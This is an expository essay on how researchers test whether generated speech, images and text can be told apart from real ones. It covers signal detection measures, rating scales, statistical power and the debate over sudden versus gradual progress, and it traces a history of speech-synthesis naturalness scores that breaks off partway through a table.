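# Forecasting when generated speech, images, text and conversation become indistinguishable from the human or real thing

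## What indistinguishable means and how it is tested

Generative systems are programs that produce speech, pictures, video, text or conversation. Researchers measure how realistic this output is mostly by asking people which samples are real. A system reaches the indistinguishability threshold when a stated group of judges, in a stated test, can do no better than guessing at telling its output from genuine items.

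It is an open question whether systems become indistinguishable gradually or suddenly. Their output may improve by degrees and fool a few more people every year. Or a synthetic voice may keep sounding synthetic because of a single flaw, however good the rest of it has become, and then pass almost everywhere soon after someone fixes that flaw. Gradual progress would give forecasters years of warning. If progress is sudden, they would get very little, and the fact that today's fakes fool nobody would be poor evidence about next year's. Anyone who wants to settle this from the historical record has to know what the tests in it measured, because the same system can pass one test and fail another.

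### Five things to fix first

"Indistinguishable" has a definite meaning only once researchers specify who judges, how long the judges look or listen, how the generated items are selected, what real material they are compared with, and what result counts as a pass.

Age makes a large difference to how well people can tell generated images from real ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, compared AI models with 1,667 adults who had judged portraits one at a time, half real photographs and half recreations by the image generators ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Adults in their 20s got 88.5% right and adults in their 60s got 65.9%. A somewhat better generator could pass the threshold for people in their 60s while remaining far from it for people in their 20s. Averages also hide how well the best individuals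 do. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, tested photographs and 2024-era generated images on a public website with 50,444 participants. Of those who saw at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with the roughly 1% expected if everyone had been guessing.

People also catch more generated images when they have longer to look. Kamali and colleagues varied viewing time at random, and the share of generated images that people caught rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five seconds and 82% at twenty. The share of generated images that fooled more than half of their viewers fell from 43% at one second to 17% at twenty. Someone scrolling through a feed is presumably closer to the one-second condition.

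Test results also depend on how images are selected. The same team had made over 3,000 images and kept the 450 most convincing. They later reran the prompts for 39 of those and kept all 482 resulting images. The hand-picked images were harder to spot than 84% of the unpicked ones, so a system's best work can pass a test that its ordinary output fails. Selection also affected the analysis, because the 76% average accuracy the team reported for generated images leaves out 68 that more than nine in ten people had correctly identified.

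An older result shows how much the real material matters. Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, a benchmark for generated images, showed people equal numbers of real and generated faces and counted mistakes of both kinds. With the image generator StyleGAN and faces 64 pixels across, judges got 50.7% wrong, which is guessing. With faces 1,024 pixels across they got 27.6% wrong. A photograph shrunk to 64 pixels has lost most of the detail that would mark it as a photograph, so the generator had much less to imitate. (Researchers later found faces from this family of generators indistinguishable from photographs, as Kim and colleagues recount, so the 27.6% is history.)

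Zhou and colleagues set the threshold for passing at a 50% error rate. *NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines synthetic speech as having human-level quality on a set of sentences if listeners' scores for it show no statistically significant difference from their scores for human recordings. Another possible rule requires only that most judges take a generated item for real. The same data can pass under one of these rules and fail under another.

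### Single items, pairs and d′

In a single-item test, the judge gets one item and says whether it is real or generated. Detection accuracy is the share of correct answers. Chance is 50% only when real and generated items are equally common. If nine in ten items are real, a judge who always says "real" scores 90%.

The fooling rate, the share of generated items that judges call real, is a more striking figure but easier to misread, because it must be compared with the share of real items that they call real. In the 64-pixel test, judges called 62.2% of the generated faces real, and 60.7% of the real ones, so they could not tell the two apart. If they had accepted 95% of the real faces, the same 62.2% would have meant that they could tell them apart fairly well.

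Psychologists separate what a judge can perceive from what a judge is inclined to answer with signal detection theory. Suppose that every item gives the judge some impression of fakeness. The impression varies from item to item, but on average it is stronger for generated items. The theory treats the two sets of impressions as two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The judge has a personal cutoff, the criterion, and calls anything above it generated. If H is the share of generated items that the judge calls generated, and F the share of real items that the judge wrongly calls generated, then

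d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with H at 93.32% and F at 30.85%. The two z values are 1.5 and −0.5, and d′ is 2. A d′ of zero means that the curves coincide and the judge has nothing to go on.

Moving the cutoff changes accuracy even when d′ stays the same. A judge with a d′ of 1 and a cutoff midway between the peaks gets 69% right. If the same judge becomes reluctant to answer "fake" and moves the cutoff to 2.5 standard deviations above the average real item, the judge catches about 7% of the generated items, wrongly accuses fewer than 1% of the real ones, and scores 53%. That looks like guessing, though the judge perceives as much as before. An accuracy near 50% can therefore come from people who cannot tell the difference, or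 from people who can partly tell but nearly always answer "real".

Judges can also lean toward answering "fake". Visitors to the website of Kamali and colleagues at first called 63% of images fake, but this lean eased after a few images. AI judges lean further toward "fake" than people do. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the model Claude Fable 5 had a d′ of 3.4, against about 2.4 for adults in their 20s, yet it scored only 88.6% because it called 22.7% of the real photographs fake. With a neutral criterion, the same d′ would give about 96%. Training can also shift a judge's criterion without improving perception. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) computed d′ and the criterion separately because its course used 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, which might simply have taught the analysts to answer "fake" more often.

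A paired test gets rid of most of this trouble. The judge receives one real and one generated item and must pick the real one, so a general inclination to answer "real" is no use. The judge compares two impressions, each with its own random variation. The difference between them averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, which gives

accuracy in a paired test = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

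| d′ | Single-item accuracy, neutral cutoff | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 57% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The formula assumes that d′ is the same in both tests. In practice, having a genuine item for comparison may help a judge notice differences they would otherwise miss, which would make the gap between the two tests wider than the table suggests. Despite these advantages, paired designs were "relatively rare" in the research reviewed by *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022). A decent argument for testing single items is that fakes outside the laboratory seldom appear next to the original.

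### Rating scales

Speech researchers usually ask listeners how good a sample sounds, rather than whether it is real. To get a mean opinion score (MOS), they have listeners rate samples one at a time from 1 to 5, then average the ratings. A MOS has no fixed meaning outside its own test, because listeners score each sample partly against the others they hear. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) tells reviewers not to accept comparisons of MOS values across papers.

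In a comparative MOS (CMOS) test, listeners hear two samples, often a synthetic one and a human recording, and score one against the other from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic speech, recommends CMOS for fine differences when ordinary scores cluster near the top of the scale. The International Telecommunication Union defines a third design, MUSHRA, in its *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). Listeners rate several versions of a clip side by side from 0 to 100, using a labelled human recording as the reference. The versions include an unlabelled copy of that recording and a deliberately degraded "anchor".

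The choice of scale can determine whether synthetic speech seems indistinguishable from human speech. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) tested a Hindi version of a speech system called VITS on two scales. On MUSHRA it scored 68 against 84 for the human recordings, an apparently wide gap, but on CMOS it scored −0.10, almost level with them. The researchers suspect that MUSHRA listeners mark a sample down for differing from the labelled reference, even when the difference is natural. This fits their finding that the Hindi anchor, which was meant to be the bad sample, scored 71, higher than every synthetic system.

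Even a CMOS of exactly zero would not establish indistinguishability, because it could be the average of strong preferences in opposite directions. A synthetic voice might also sound cleaner than any real recording, which could earn it a higher quality rating but make it easy to identify.

### How many judgments a pass requires

A test that finds no difference may just have been too small to find one. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that exists. To tell a true accuracy p from 50%, with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

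n = (0.98 + 0.84 √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

independent judgments. For an accuracy of 57%, which is what a d′ of 0.25 gives in a paired test, that is about 400. For 52% it is about 4,900. As a system improves, then, a small test will announce that it has crossed the threshold while a large one still picks up a difference.

One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent judgments. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, repeated 113 listening tests and compared the scores. The standard formulas had understated the error by a factor of 1.67 in paired preference tests and 2.83 in MOS tests. The number of judgments needed rises with the square of the error, so a paired test with that much clustering would need about 1,100 judgments to match the precision of 400 independent ones.

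A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not establish that there is no difference, and Cooper and colleagues warn against using it to claim equivalence. A rule like the one Tan and colleagues adopted also creates an incentive to collect fewer judgments, since that makes it easier to pass. To limit this problem, they require at least 50 sentences, with more than 20 judges for each, and present the samples side by side.

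The proper tool is an equivalence test. The researcher chooses in advance a margin around 50% that is too small to matter, then must show that the plausible range for judges' true accuracy lies entirely within it. No finite test can show that accuracy is exactly 50%. If judges are guessing, showing with 80% power that their accuracy is within five points of 50% takes about 860 independent judgments, and showing that it is within two points takes about 5,400.

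### One system, two verdicts

In an invented example, a company tests a voice generator with a d′ of 0.5 on listeners who are reluctant to call any voice fake. It plays them 100 clips one at a time, half genuine and half generated. The listeners call 8 of the 50 generated clips and 3 of the 50 genuine ones fake, so 55 of their 100 answers are right. Guessing would score at least that high about 18% of the time. The company can truthfully report that its voice fooled people 84% of the time and that accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. It might leave out that the genuine clips passed 94% of the time, or that the plausible range for accuracy ran from 45% to 65%.

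A rival laboratory takes the same generator and plays similar listeners 100 pairs of human and generated voices. The listeners pick the human voice in 64. If they were only guessing, they would do at least that well about three times in a thousand, so the generator fails the test.

Whether listeners rate synthetic speech as highly as human recordings can depend on how they compare the two. Tan and colleagues tested an English version of the speech synthesis system VITS on 50 sentences, with 20 judges for each. When the judges rated samples singly, VITS averaged 4.49 and the human recordings 4.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). When they compared the two side by side, VITS scored −0.19 relative to the recordings. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur about three times in ten thousand.

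## How steady improvement can end in a sudden crossing

Suppose people could easily spot a generator's output three years ago and now they can't. The output may have improved steadily, or engineers may have fixed one stubborn flaw. Much of the change may also come from how researchers scored the tests, when companies released their systems, or what the judges had learned. These explanations have different implications for the next generator.

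### Smooth approach

The simplest possibility is that the gap between generated and real items shrinks by a similar proportion each year. If d′ starts at 2 and halves every year, accuracy in a paired test falls from 92% to 76%, 64%, 57% and then 53.5%, approaching 50% but never reaching it.

Someone will announce a crossing anyway, because small tests miss small differences. A laboratory that always collects 100 independent judgments will probably find a difference in the third year, but in the fourth it will miss the difference about seven times in ten. A laboratory that collects 400 can keep finding the difference for roughly one more year, though the generator doesn't change abruptly when either laboratory stops finding it.

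### One last flaw

Judges don't need to find everything wrong with a fake, because one giveaway is enough. Let pᵢ be the probability that a judge notices flaw i. If noticing one flaw makes a judge no more or less likely to notice another, then

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A hypothetical synthetic voice has four flaws. Listeners notice its odd breathing with probability 0.6, its mispronounced names with 0.5, a faint buzz with 0.4 and its flat intonation with 0.9. They miss all four only 1.2% of the time (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1), so they catch 98.8% of clips. The left half of the table shows what happens if engineers fix the flaws in that order. The right half shows what happens if they weaken all four together, shrinking every pᵢ by the same factor.

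| Flaws fixed so far | Detection rate | Strength of all four flaws | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | Full | 98.8% |
| Breathing | 97% | Three quarters | 92% |
| Breathing, names | 94% | Half | 77% |
| Breathing, names, buzz | 90% | One quarter | 48% |
| All four | 0% | Zero | 0% |

The first three repairs cut detection by less than nine points in total, and the fourth cuts it by ninety. Until the fourth repair, anyone tracking the detection rate would have thought the voice was barely improving. When the flaws fade together, detection also falls faster toward the end, but smoothly. Between the last two rows, it is 27% with the flaws at one eighth strength and 14% at one sixteenth.

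Fixing a flaw only helps with clips whose other flaws the listener would have missed, which is why fixing the breathing first achieves so little. If the engineers had started with the intonation and then fixed the others in the same order, detection would have fallen much more evenly, from 98.8% to 88%, 70%, 40% and 0%. Engineers have every reason to work on the most obvious flaw first, so a sudden drop in detection requires that flaw to be among the hardest to fix.

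AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of arguments for sudden jumps on the way to artificial general intelligence, makes a general version of this objection. If crossing a threshold would pay unusually well, developers should spend more on reaching it, until the cost offsets much of the gain. The review also points out that people can often fill in for whatever a machine does badly. For example, a studio could hire an actor to supply the intonation long before software could manage it. By contrast, If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a companion page to a book about superintelligence, suggests that any of a dozen factors might be the "missing piece" that sets off rapid progress in AI. Neither argument can settle whether synthetic voices or pictures cross suddenly, because that depends on which flaw disappears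 last and how noticeable it is.

The formula comes from research on perception, where it is called probability summation. Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli (2013), in *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, trace it to work on hearing in 1921 and on vision in the 1960s and 1970s. A listener might identify a spoken syllable from either its low or its high frequencies, and misses it only if both attempts fail. Applying the formula to fakes requires some strong assumptions.

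The most obvious assumption is that listeners notice each flaw independently. If those who miss one flaw tend to miss the others too, the final drop in detection is steeper. In the extreme case, where everyone who notices any flaw also notices the intonation, detection would stay at 90% through the first three repairs, then fall to zero when the intonation is fixed.

Weak flaws might also add up to a general impression of fakeness. Dubois and colleagues call this alternative linear summation, in which the observer pools the evidence before deciding. If four flaws each had a d′ of 0.5, a judge who pooled them perfectly would have a d′ of 1 (the square root of the sum of the squares). Fixing the flaws one at a time would lower paired accuracy gradually, from 76% to 73%, 69%, 64% and finally 50%. In a survey of 23 papers, Dubois and colleagues found that people pool cues well when they perceive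 them as aspects of the same object and poorly otherwise, though the researchers mostly had to guess how observers had perceived the cues. It isn't clear whether listeners would perceive a buzz and a mispronounced name as aspects of the same object. The formula also may not suit plainly visible differences. *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes* expresses doubt that independent chances of detection could explain how people rated such differences.

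The formula also assumes that judges never see a flaw in a genuine item. Kingdom, Baldwin and Schmidtmann (2015), in *Modeling probability and additive summation for detection across multiple mechanisms*, consider that assumption incorrect and recommend using d′, which allows for false alarms. Accuracy still drops suddenly when calculated from d′. With three minor flaws (d′ of 0.5 each) and one major flaw (d′ of 2), perfect pooling gives a paired accuracy of 94%. Fixing the three minor flaws lowers it to 92%, and then fixing the major one lowers it to 50%.

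A similar effect can arise inside the generator, because an item comes out right only if every part of it does. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a small image generator on coloured shapes, then asked it for a small blue triangle, a combination missing from its training data. The generator got shapes and sizes roughly right by its fourth pass through the data, but it was still drawing the triangle in red long afterwards and produced a blue one only around the fortieth pass. When the researchers multiplied the scores for shape, size and colour, performance stayed low and then rose sharply, whereas adding the scores made the same training run look smooth.

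Okawa and colleagues also give a toy formula. If a generator has a probability p of learning each of n abilities at every step, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ. When p is 0.1, the chance that it has any one ability is 41% after five steps, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. The chance that it has all of four abilities is 3%, 18% and 60% after the same numbers of steps. The formula models how a generator learns to combine concepts, not how realistic its output is, and the researchers warn against applying their results directly to large generators.

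### A pass mark over a smooth measure

Sometimes the jump comes from how an ability is scored. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a binary ability as the probability that an underlying score exceeds a pass mark. That probability can rise sharply while the score rises slowly. Suppose a company calls a clip convincing if most of 101 viewers take it for real. If each viewer independently has a 45% chance of doing so, about 16% of clips pass, but if the chance is 55%, about 84% pass.

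Researchers have argued for years about whether this explains sudden gains in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), when the score jumped. Wei and colleagues saw that scoring without partial credit might be partly responsible, since on six tasks models had been giving more and more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on many classification tasks.

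Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute much more of the apparent suddenness to scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and only perfect answers count, it scores about p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. Testing with more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities previously listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

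Several later results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four tests of exam knowledge and mathematics, models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved. The turning point remained when the researchers rescored two of these tests with continuous measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under a different metric.

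Continuous scores don't necessarily make results predictable. In a follow-up paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely models' scores on individual exam questions tracked the computing power used in training. When the score was the raw log-probability of the right answer, about 90% of questions on a science test had a correlation above 0.75. When the score also included the probability the model gave to the wrong options, only 40% did.

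In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues offer perhaps the most useful explanation for a forecaster. They trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on adding longer numbers than any in their training data. At many sizes the models split into two clusters, successes and failures, even on a continuous measure. The share of successes rose mostly gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump when a run happened to succeed. That model really would be better at the task, even though the chance of success had been rising slowly.

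The dispute has since narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps, and that researchers still can't say which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

Tests of realism often use pass marks, such as "no significant difference from chance" or "fooled most viewers", so it makes sense to look at the underlying d′. A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found that a language model's smoothly falling loss concealed sudden breakthroughs on small groups of similar examples. Similarly, if generated portraits lost their last flaw one year, crowd scenes the next and street signs the year after, viewers' average accuracy at spotting fakes could fall smoothly while their accuracy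 on each kind of picture dropped suddenly.

### Gaps between releases

The public usually encounters a generator only when a company releases it. If d′ halves every year but companies release nothing new for three years, paired accuracy drops from 92% to 57% between one release and the next.

Researchers can create similar gaps by testing too few systems, or by testing one system too rarely during training. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their work, OpenAI offered GPT-3 in only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which followed language models through training, several improvements seemed to arrive at once in one model, possibly because the researchers had sampled it less often at that stage.

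AI Impacts sensibly measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. A 2007 jump in computer chess equalled a little over five years of progress. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and the group had verified only about five of these. By this standard the fall from 92% to 57% is not a jump, since three years of progress took three years. The last repair to the invented voice would stand out clearly, because the repair before it had cut detection by four points, and at that rate the remaining ninety points would have taken more than twenty repairs.

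### Judges who learn

A d′ value depends on the judges as well as the generator, so it can rise again while the generator stays the same. One reason is that judges may not know where to look at first. In one model from Kingdom and colleagues, an observer adds up evidence from Q places when only one contains a signal. The other places add only noise, which reduces d′ by a factor of √Q.

This arithmetic was developed for simple visual patterns, but it also applies to fakes. Suppose a generated face has a telltale reflection in the eyes, and a judge who looks only at that reflection has a d′ of 2. A judge who gives equal weight to the reflection and fifteen irrelevant details has a d′ of 2/√16, or 0.5, and picks the real face from a pair 64% of the time. Once someone points out the reflection, the same judge could be right 92% of the time.

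One widely read article about how to spot fakes can therefore reverse a crossing that researchers established with untrained judges. Engineers can read the article too, and readers keep their advantage only until the engineers correct the reflection that gives the fakes away.

### Telling the explanations apart

Judges' reasons for calling something fake are useful evidence and easy to collect. If fixing one last flaw would make a generator's output suddenly pass as real, the people who still catch it should increasingly name that flaw. With the invented voice's first three flaws gone, they would all mention the intonation. If the flaws are fading together, fewer people should be able to give a reason, and no single cue should dominate. People can be wrong about what tipped them off, so researchers shouldn't rely on this evidence alone.

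Swapping components is a better test. An experimenter could put the synthetic voice's intonation into an otherwise human recording. Listeners should then catch about 90% of the clips, whatever else is wrong with the generator. Repeating this for each component gives every pᵢ separately. If the formula then fails to predict how often listeners catch the complete synthetic voice, the flaws don't combine independently. The reverse swap, which gives the synthetic voice a human speaker's intonation, is less informative. It cuts detection from 90% to zero if intonation is the only flaw left, but only from 98.8% to 88% if all four flaws are still present, so a small effect doesn't show that the intonation was fine.

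A stepwise fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, since a last flaw, a pass mark and a gap between releases can all produce one. Rescoring the same answers as d′ should smooth out a step caused by a pass mark. Testing intermediate versions, or rival generators from the same period, should fill in a gap between releases. A step caused by a last flaw should remain after both checks and coincide with the repair of that flaw. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly recommends checking whether a jump persists under other metrics and within subsets of the test, and looking for a mechanism behind it.

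Researchers can tell whether judges are learning only if they keep some of the same output from an old generator in each new test. If today's judges do better on those items than earlier judges did, people have become harder to fool. In that case, steady accuracy against the newest generators would mean that the generators had improved too.

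## Synthetic speech: naturalness scores from 2008 to 2026

Researchers have run large listening tests on synthetic speech since 2005, when the Blizzard Challenge began. In this nearly annual challenge, universities and companies build voices from the same recordings, and a large panel of listeners rates the voices, usually alongside real speech. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026), who has led the challenge since 2007, finds that synthetic speech became steadily more natural for decades. But he calls the latest improvement "a step change", because synthetic voices may now be good enough to pass for human.

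Both findings can be right if quality rose smoothly past the point where listeners stop noticing flaws. The listening tests are of limited help in checking this because most measured how natural a voice sounded, and far fewer measured whether listeners thought it was real.

### From joined recordings to neural networks

A text-to-speech program has to work out how to pronounce a text and then produce the sound. From the late 1990s, the best programs produced the sound by unit selection, which meant cutting up hours of one speaker's recordings and joining suitable fragments. According to King, this method gave the first voices good enough for mainstream commercial use, such as automated telephone lines. The first voices of Siri and Alexa later used it too. Every fragment was real speech, but listeners could hear flaws where the fragments met.

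The main alternative was to build a statistical model of speech. Engineers reduced recordings to a few numbers, such as pitch, for every few milliseconds of sound, and trained a model to predict those numbers from text. A program called a vocoder then turned the numbers back into sound. This got rid of the joins, but the speech was often muffled or buzzy. One reason was that people can say a sentence in many ways and the model predicted something like an average of them, which blurred the sound and flattened the intonation. The vocoder also introduced flaws, even when engineers converted a human recording into numbers and straight back again without using the model.

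*Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech* (King, 2014) reports that in every Blizzard Challenge up to then, the entry that listeners rated most natural had used joined fragments of recorded speech. Listeners could write down the words more accurately, however, when a statistical model generated the speech. Some teams therefore combined the two methods, using a statistical model to choose which fragments to join, and these hybrids produced the most natural entries for years.

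Neural networks first replaced the statistical models, then the vocoders, and by 2020 every Blizzard entry was fully neural. Many current systems generate speech much as a chatbot generates text, by predicting sound codes one after another, and can imitate a speaker from a recording a few seconds long. They also choose one way of saying a sentence at random instead of averaging the possibilities, which makes the speech livelier but less predictable. King points out that many of them handle text worse than older programs did, and make what other researchers have called "silly errors" with things like abbreviations.

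### Twelve years of voices in one test

Like other MOS results, Blizzard scores from different years are not comparable. For *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) therefore had one panel rate old samples from different years. They included English entries from six Blizzard Challenges and from three Voice Conversion Challenges, in which teams turn one speaker's recording into another speaker's voice. They also added neural voices from ESPnet, an open-source toolkit. There were 187 systems, counting the human recordings. Each of the 304 listeners rated one sample from every system on the usual scale from 1 to 5.

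| Source | Best synthetic MOS | Significantly different from that source's human speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Blizzard 2008 | 3.63 | Yes |
| Blizzard 2009 | 3.87 | Yes |
| Blizzard 2010 | 4.27 | No |
| Blizzard 2011 | 4.12 | Yes |
| Blizzard 2013 | 4.01 | No |
| Blizzard 2016 | 3.63 | No |
| Voice conversion 2016 | 2.86 | Yes |
| Voice conversion 2018 | 3.55 | No |
| Voice conversion 2020 | 3.88 | No |
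| ESPnet | 4.33 | No |

The Blizzard scores did not improve between 2008 and 2016, and the best 2016 entry did significantly worse than the best from 2013, probably because the teams had different speakers and texts to work with. In 2016 the recordings were of children's stories. The panel rated even human readings of book sentences lower than human readings of news (4.09 against 4.36), perhaps because expressive reading sounds odd out of context. Recording quality also mattered. The same person supplied the voice in 2008 and 2009, but listeners significantly preferred the 2009 recordings, which were cleaner.

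To allow for such preferences, Cooper and Yamagishi standardized each listener's ratings within each challenge, then measured how far every entry fell below that year's human speech. On this measure, the best entry came closer to human speech each year, apart from one exceptionally good entry in 2010. This is probably the best evidence that synthetic speech improved gradually before neural networks became dominant, although the standardized scale still depends on how much each year's entries varied in quality.

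More surprisingly, the best voices of 2010, 2013 and 2016, from an era when voices were built by joining recordings, did not differ significantly from human speech. They had not reached parity, but the test could easily have missed a real difference. The 187 systems form 17,391 pairs, and Cooper and Yamagishi corrected for multiple comparisons. If the correction covered every pair, a difference needed a p-value below about 0.000003 to count. At that threshold, if ratings of a typical system had a standard deviation of 0.9, a voice would have had to score about 0.4 points below human speech for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

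The listeners were also native speakers of Japanese rating English. An earlier study found that Japanese and English listeners' ratings correlate very strongly, but people who agree on which voices are better can still differ in how many small mistakes they notice. And the researchers reduced all the audio to the same fairly low sampling rate, which removed the highest frequencies from the human recordings.

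A later experiment makes parity in 2013 very hard to believe. In *Back to the Future* (2022), Le Maguer, King and Harte tested the best example of each older technology from the 2013 challenge alongside four modern neural systems. Listeners rated the modern systems as more natural than the old ones but less natural than the human voice.

### WaveNet and the muffled vocoder

If there was a sudden jump in the quality of synthetic speech, the best candidate is the neural network that van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016) introduced in *WaveNet*. It did without a vocoder and generated the sound wave directly. Digital audio is a list of numbers, at least 16,000 of them for each second of speech, and WaveNet predicted each number from the ones before it. In symbols, it treated the probability of a whole recording x as

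p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …,

where each factor is the probability of the next number given all the earlier ones. At every step the network assigned a probability to each of 256 possible values, drew one, and used it to help predict the next.

Google already had a system that joined recorded pieces of speech and a statistical system, both trained on the same voices as WaveNet. In English, the better of these scored 3.86, WaveNet 4.21 and human recordings 4.55, so the gap to human speech fell from 0.69 to 0.34. In Mandarin, the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.13. This looks like a jump, because a single system closed at least half of the remaining gap in both languages.

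WaveNet's lead over joined recordings was 0.35 points in the 2016 test but only about 0.18 in Google's next one. In *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) evaluated a newer system alongside a joined-recording system and a slightly modified WaveNet, trained on a dataset of the same size and description as in 2016. WaveNet closed 42% of the gap between joined recordings and human speech, compared with 51% in 2016. The sentences, raters and scoring steps differed between the tests, so neither figure is definitive.

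The Blizzard Challenge also shows that, although WaveNet was a sudden advance, the best voices outsiders could hear took several years to change. In 2017, a year after WaveNet, a hybrid system that joined pieces of recorded speech still came first for naturalness. Two entries with vocoders ranked very high for the first time, one using a neural vocoder based on WaveNet and the other a conventional vocoder. The original WaveNet was far too slow for commercial use. In 2019, most entries combined a neural model with a neural vocoder. That year, speech experts rated one Chinese-language voice as natural as recorded speech, but the other groups of listeners did not.

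WaveNet removed the muffled sound of the old vocoders, but it sometimes stressed the wrong words. Its predictions drew on only the last 240 milliseconds of audio, too little to shape the intonation of a whole sentence. Van den Oord and colleagues fixed much of this by adding a separate model to predict pitch. They tested WaveNet with and without that model, asking listeners which of two voices they preferred.

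In English, 41% of judgments favoured WaveNet without the pitch model and 32% favoured joined recordings. Adding the pitch model widened the gap to 49% against 20%. In Mandarin, WaveNet without the pitch model only tied with the old statistical system, at 23% against 25%, but with the pitch model it won by 29% to 13%. Pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin, so mistakes there are presumably more noticeable. The Mandarin results are what one would expect if a bad enough flaw, in this case pitch, can hide the benefit of better sound.

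### Tacotron 2 and the occasional mistake

The newer system that Shen and colleagues tested, Tacotron 2, used one neural network to turn letters into a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is at each moment. A version of WaveNet then turned the spectrogram into sound. Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 and professional recordings 4.58, a difference within the margin of error. But when raters heard the two side by side, they gave Tacotron 2 an average of −0.27 on the scale from −3 to +3, a small but significant preference for the human recordings. VITS, described in the first section, showed the same pattern years later.

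Shen and colleagues also swapped parts of the system, which helps to show where its flaws were. One version scored 4.51 when WaveNet produced the sound and 3.94 when a simple algorithm did. They also trained a WaveNet to work from spectrograms of human recordings, so that the timing, stress and pronunciation were all human. It scored 4.52, no better than the complete system.

Despite that result, Tacotron 2's timing and pronunciation were not flawless. Raters in the side-by-side test mostly cited occasional mispronunciations as the reason for their preference. The researchers also checked 100 other sentences themselves and found unnatural stress or pitch in 23 and mispronunciations in six. Ratings of single sentences were apparently too coarse to register these mistakes. On 37 news headlines, which were less like its training material, Tacotron 2 scored 4.15, about the same as the earlier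 kind of WaveNet system.

Longer tests are more likely to expose occasional mistakes. If 23% of sentences have unnatural stress or pitch, a listener who hears one sentence will usually hear nothing wrong, but only about 27% of five-sentence passages will be free of mistakes, assuming the mistakes are independent. Listening tests almost always use short, isolated sentences, as King notes, so a voice could pass them long before it could read a page aloud without being recognized as synthetic.

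### A scale that moves

The experiment by Le Maguer and colleagues also shows why extrapolating a trend from naturalness scores published in different years is unreliable. When listeners rated the 2013 systems alongside modern voices, they scored the same recordings one point lower than listeners had in 2013.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, looked for the cause. Range-equalizing bias is the tendency of raters to use the whole scale whatever they are rating. Even if every voice in a test is good, the worst may get a 1 or a 2. Cooper and Yamagishi ranked the 187 systems from their earlier test, then ran four new tests on smaller and smaller groups of the top-ranked systems. The table shows how many of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems differed significantly in each test.

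| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | 304 | 2 |
| 93 | 128 | 11 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 |
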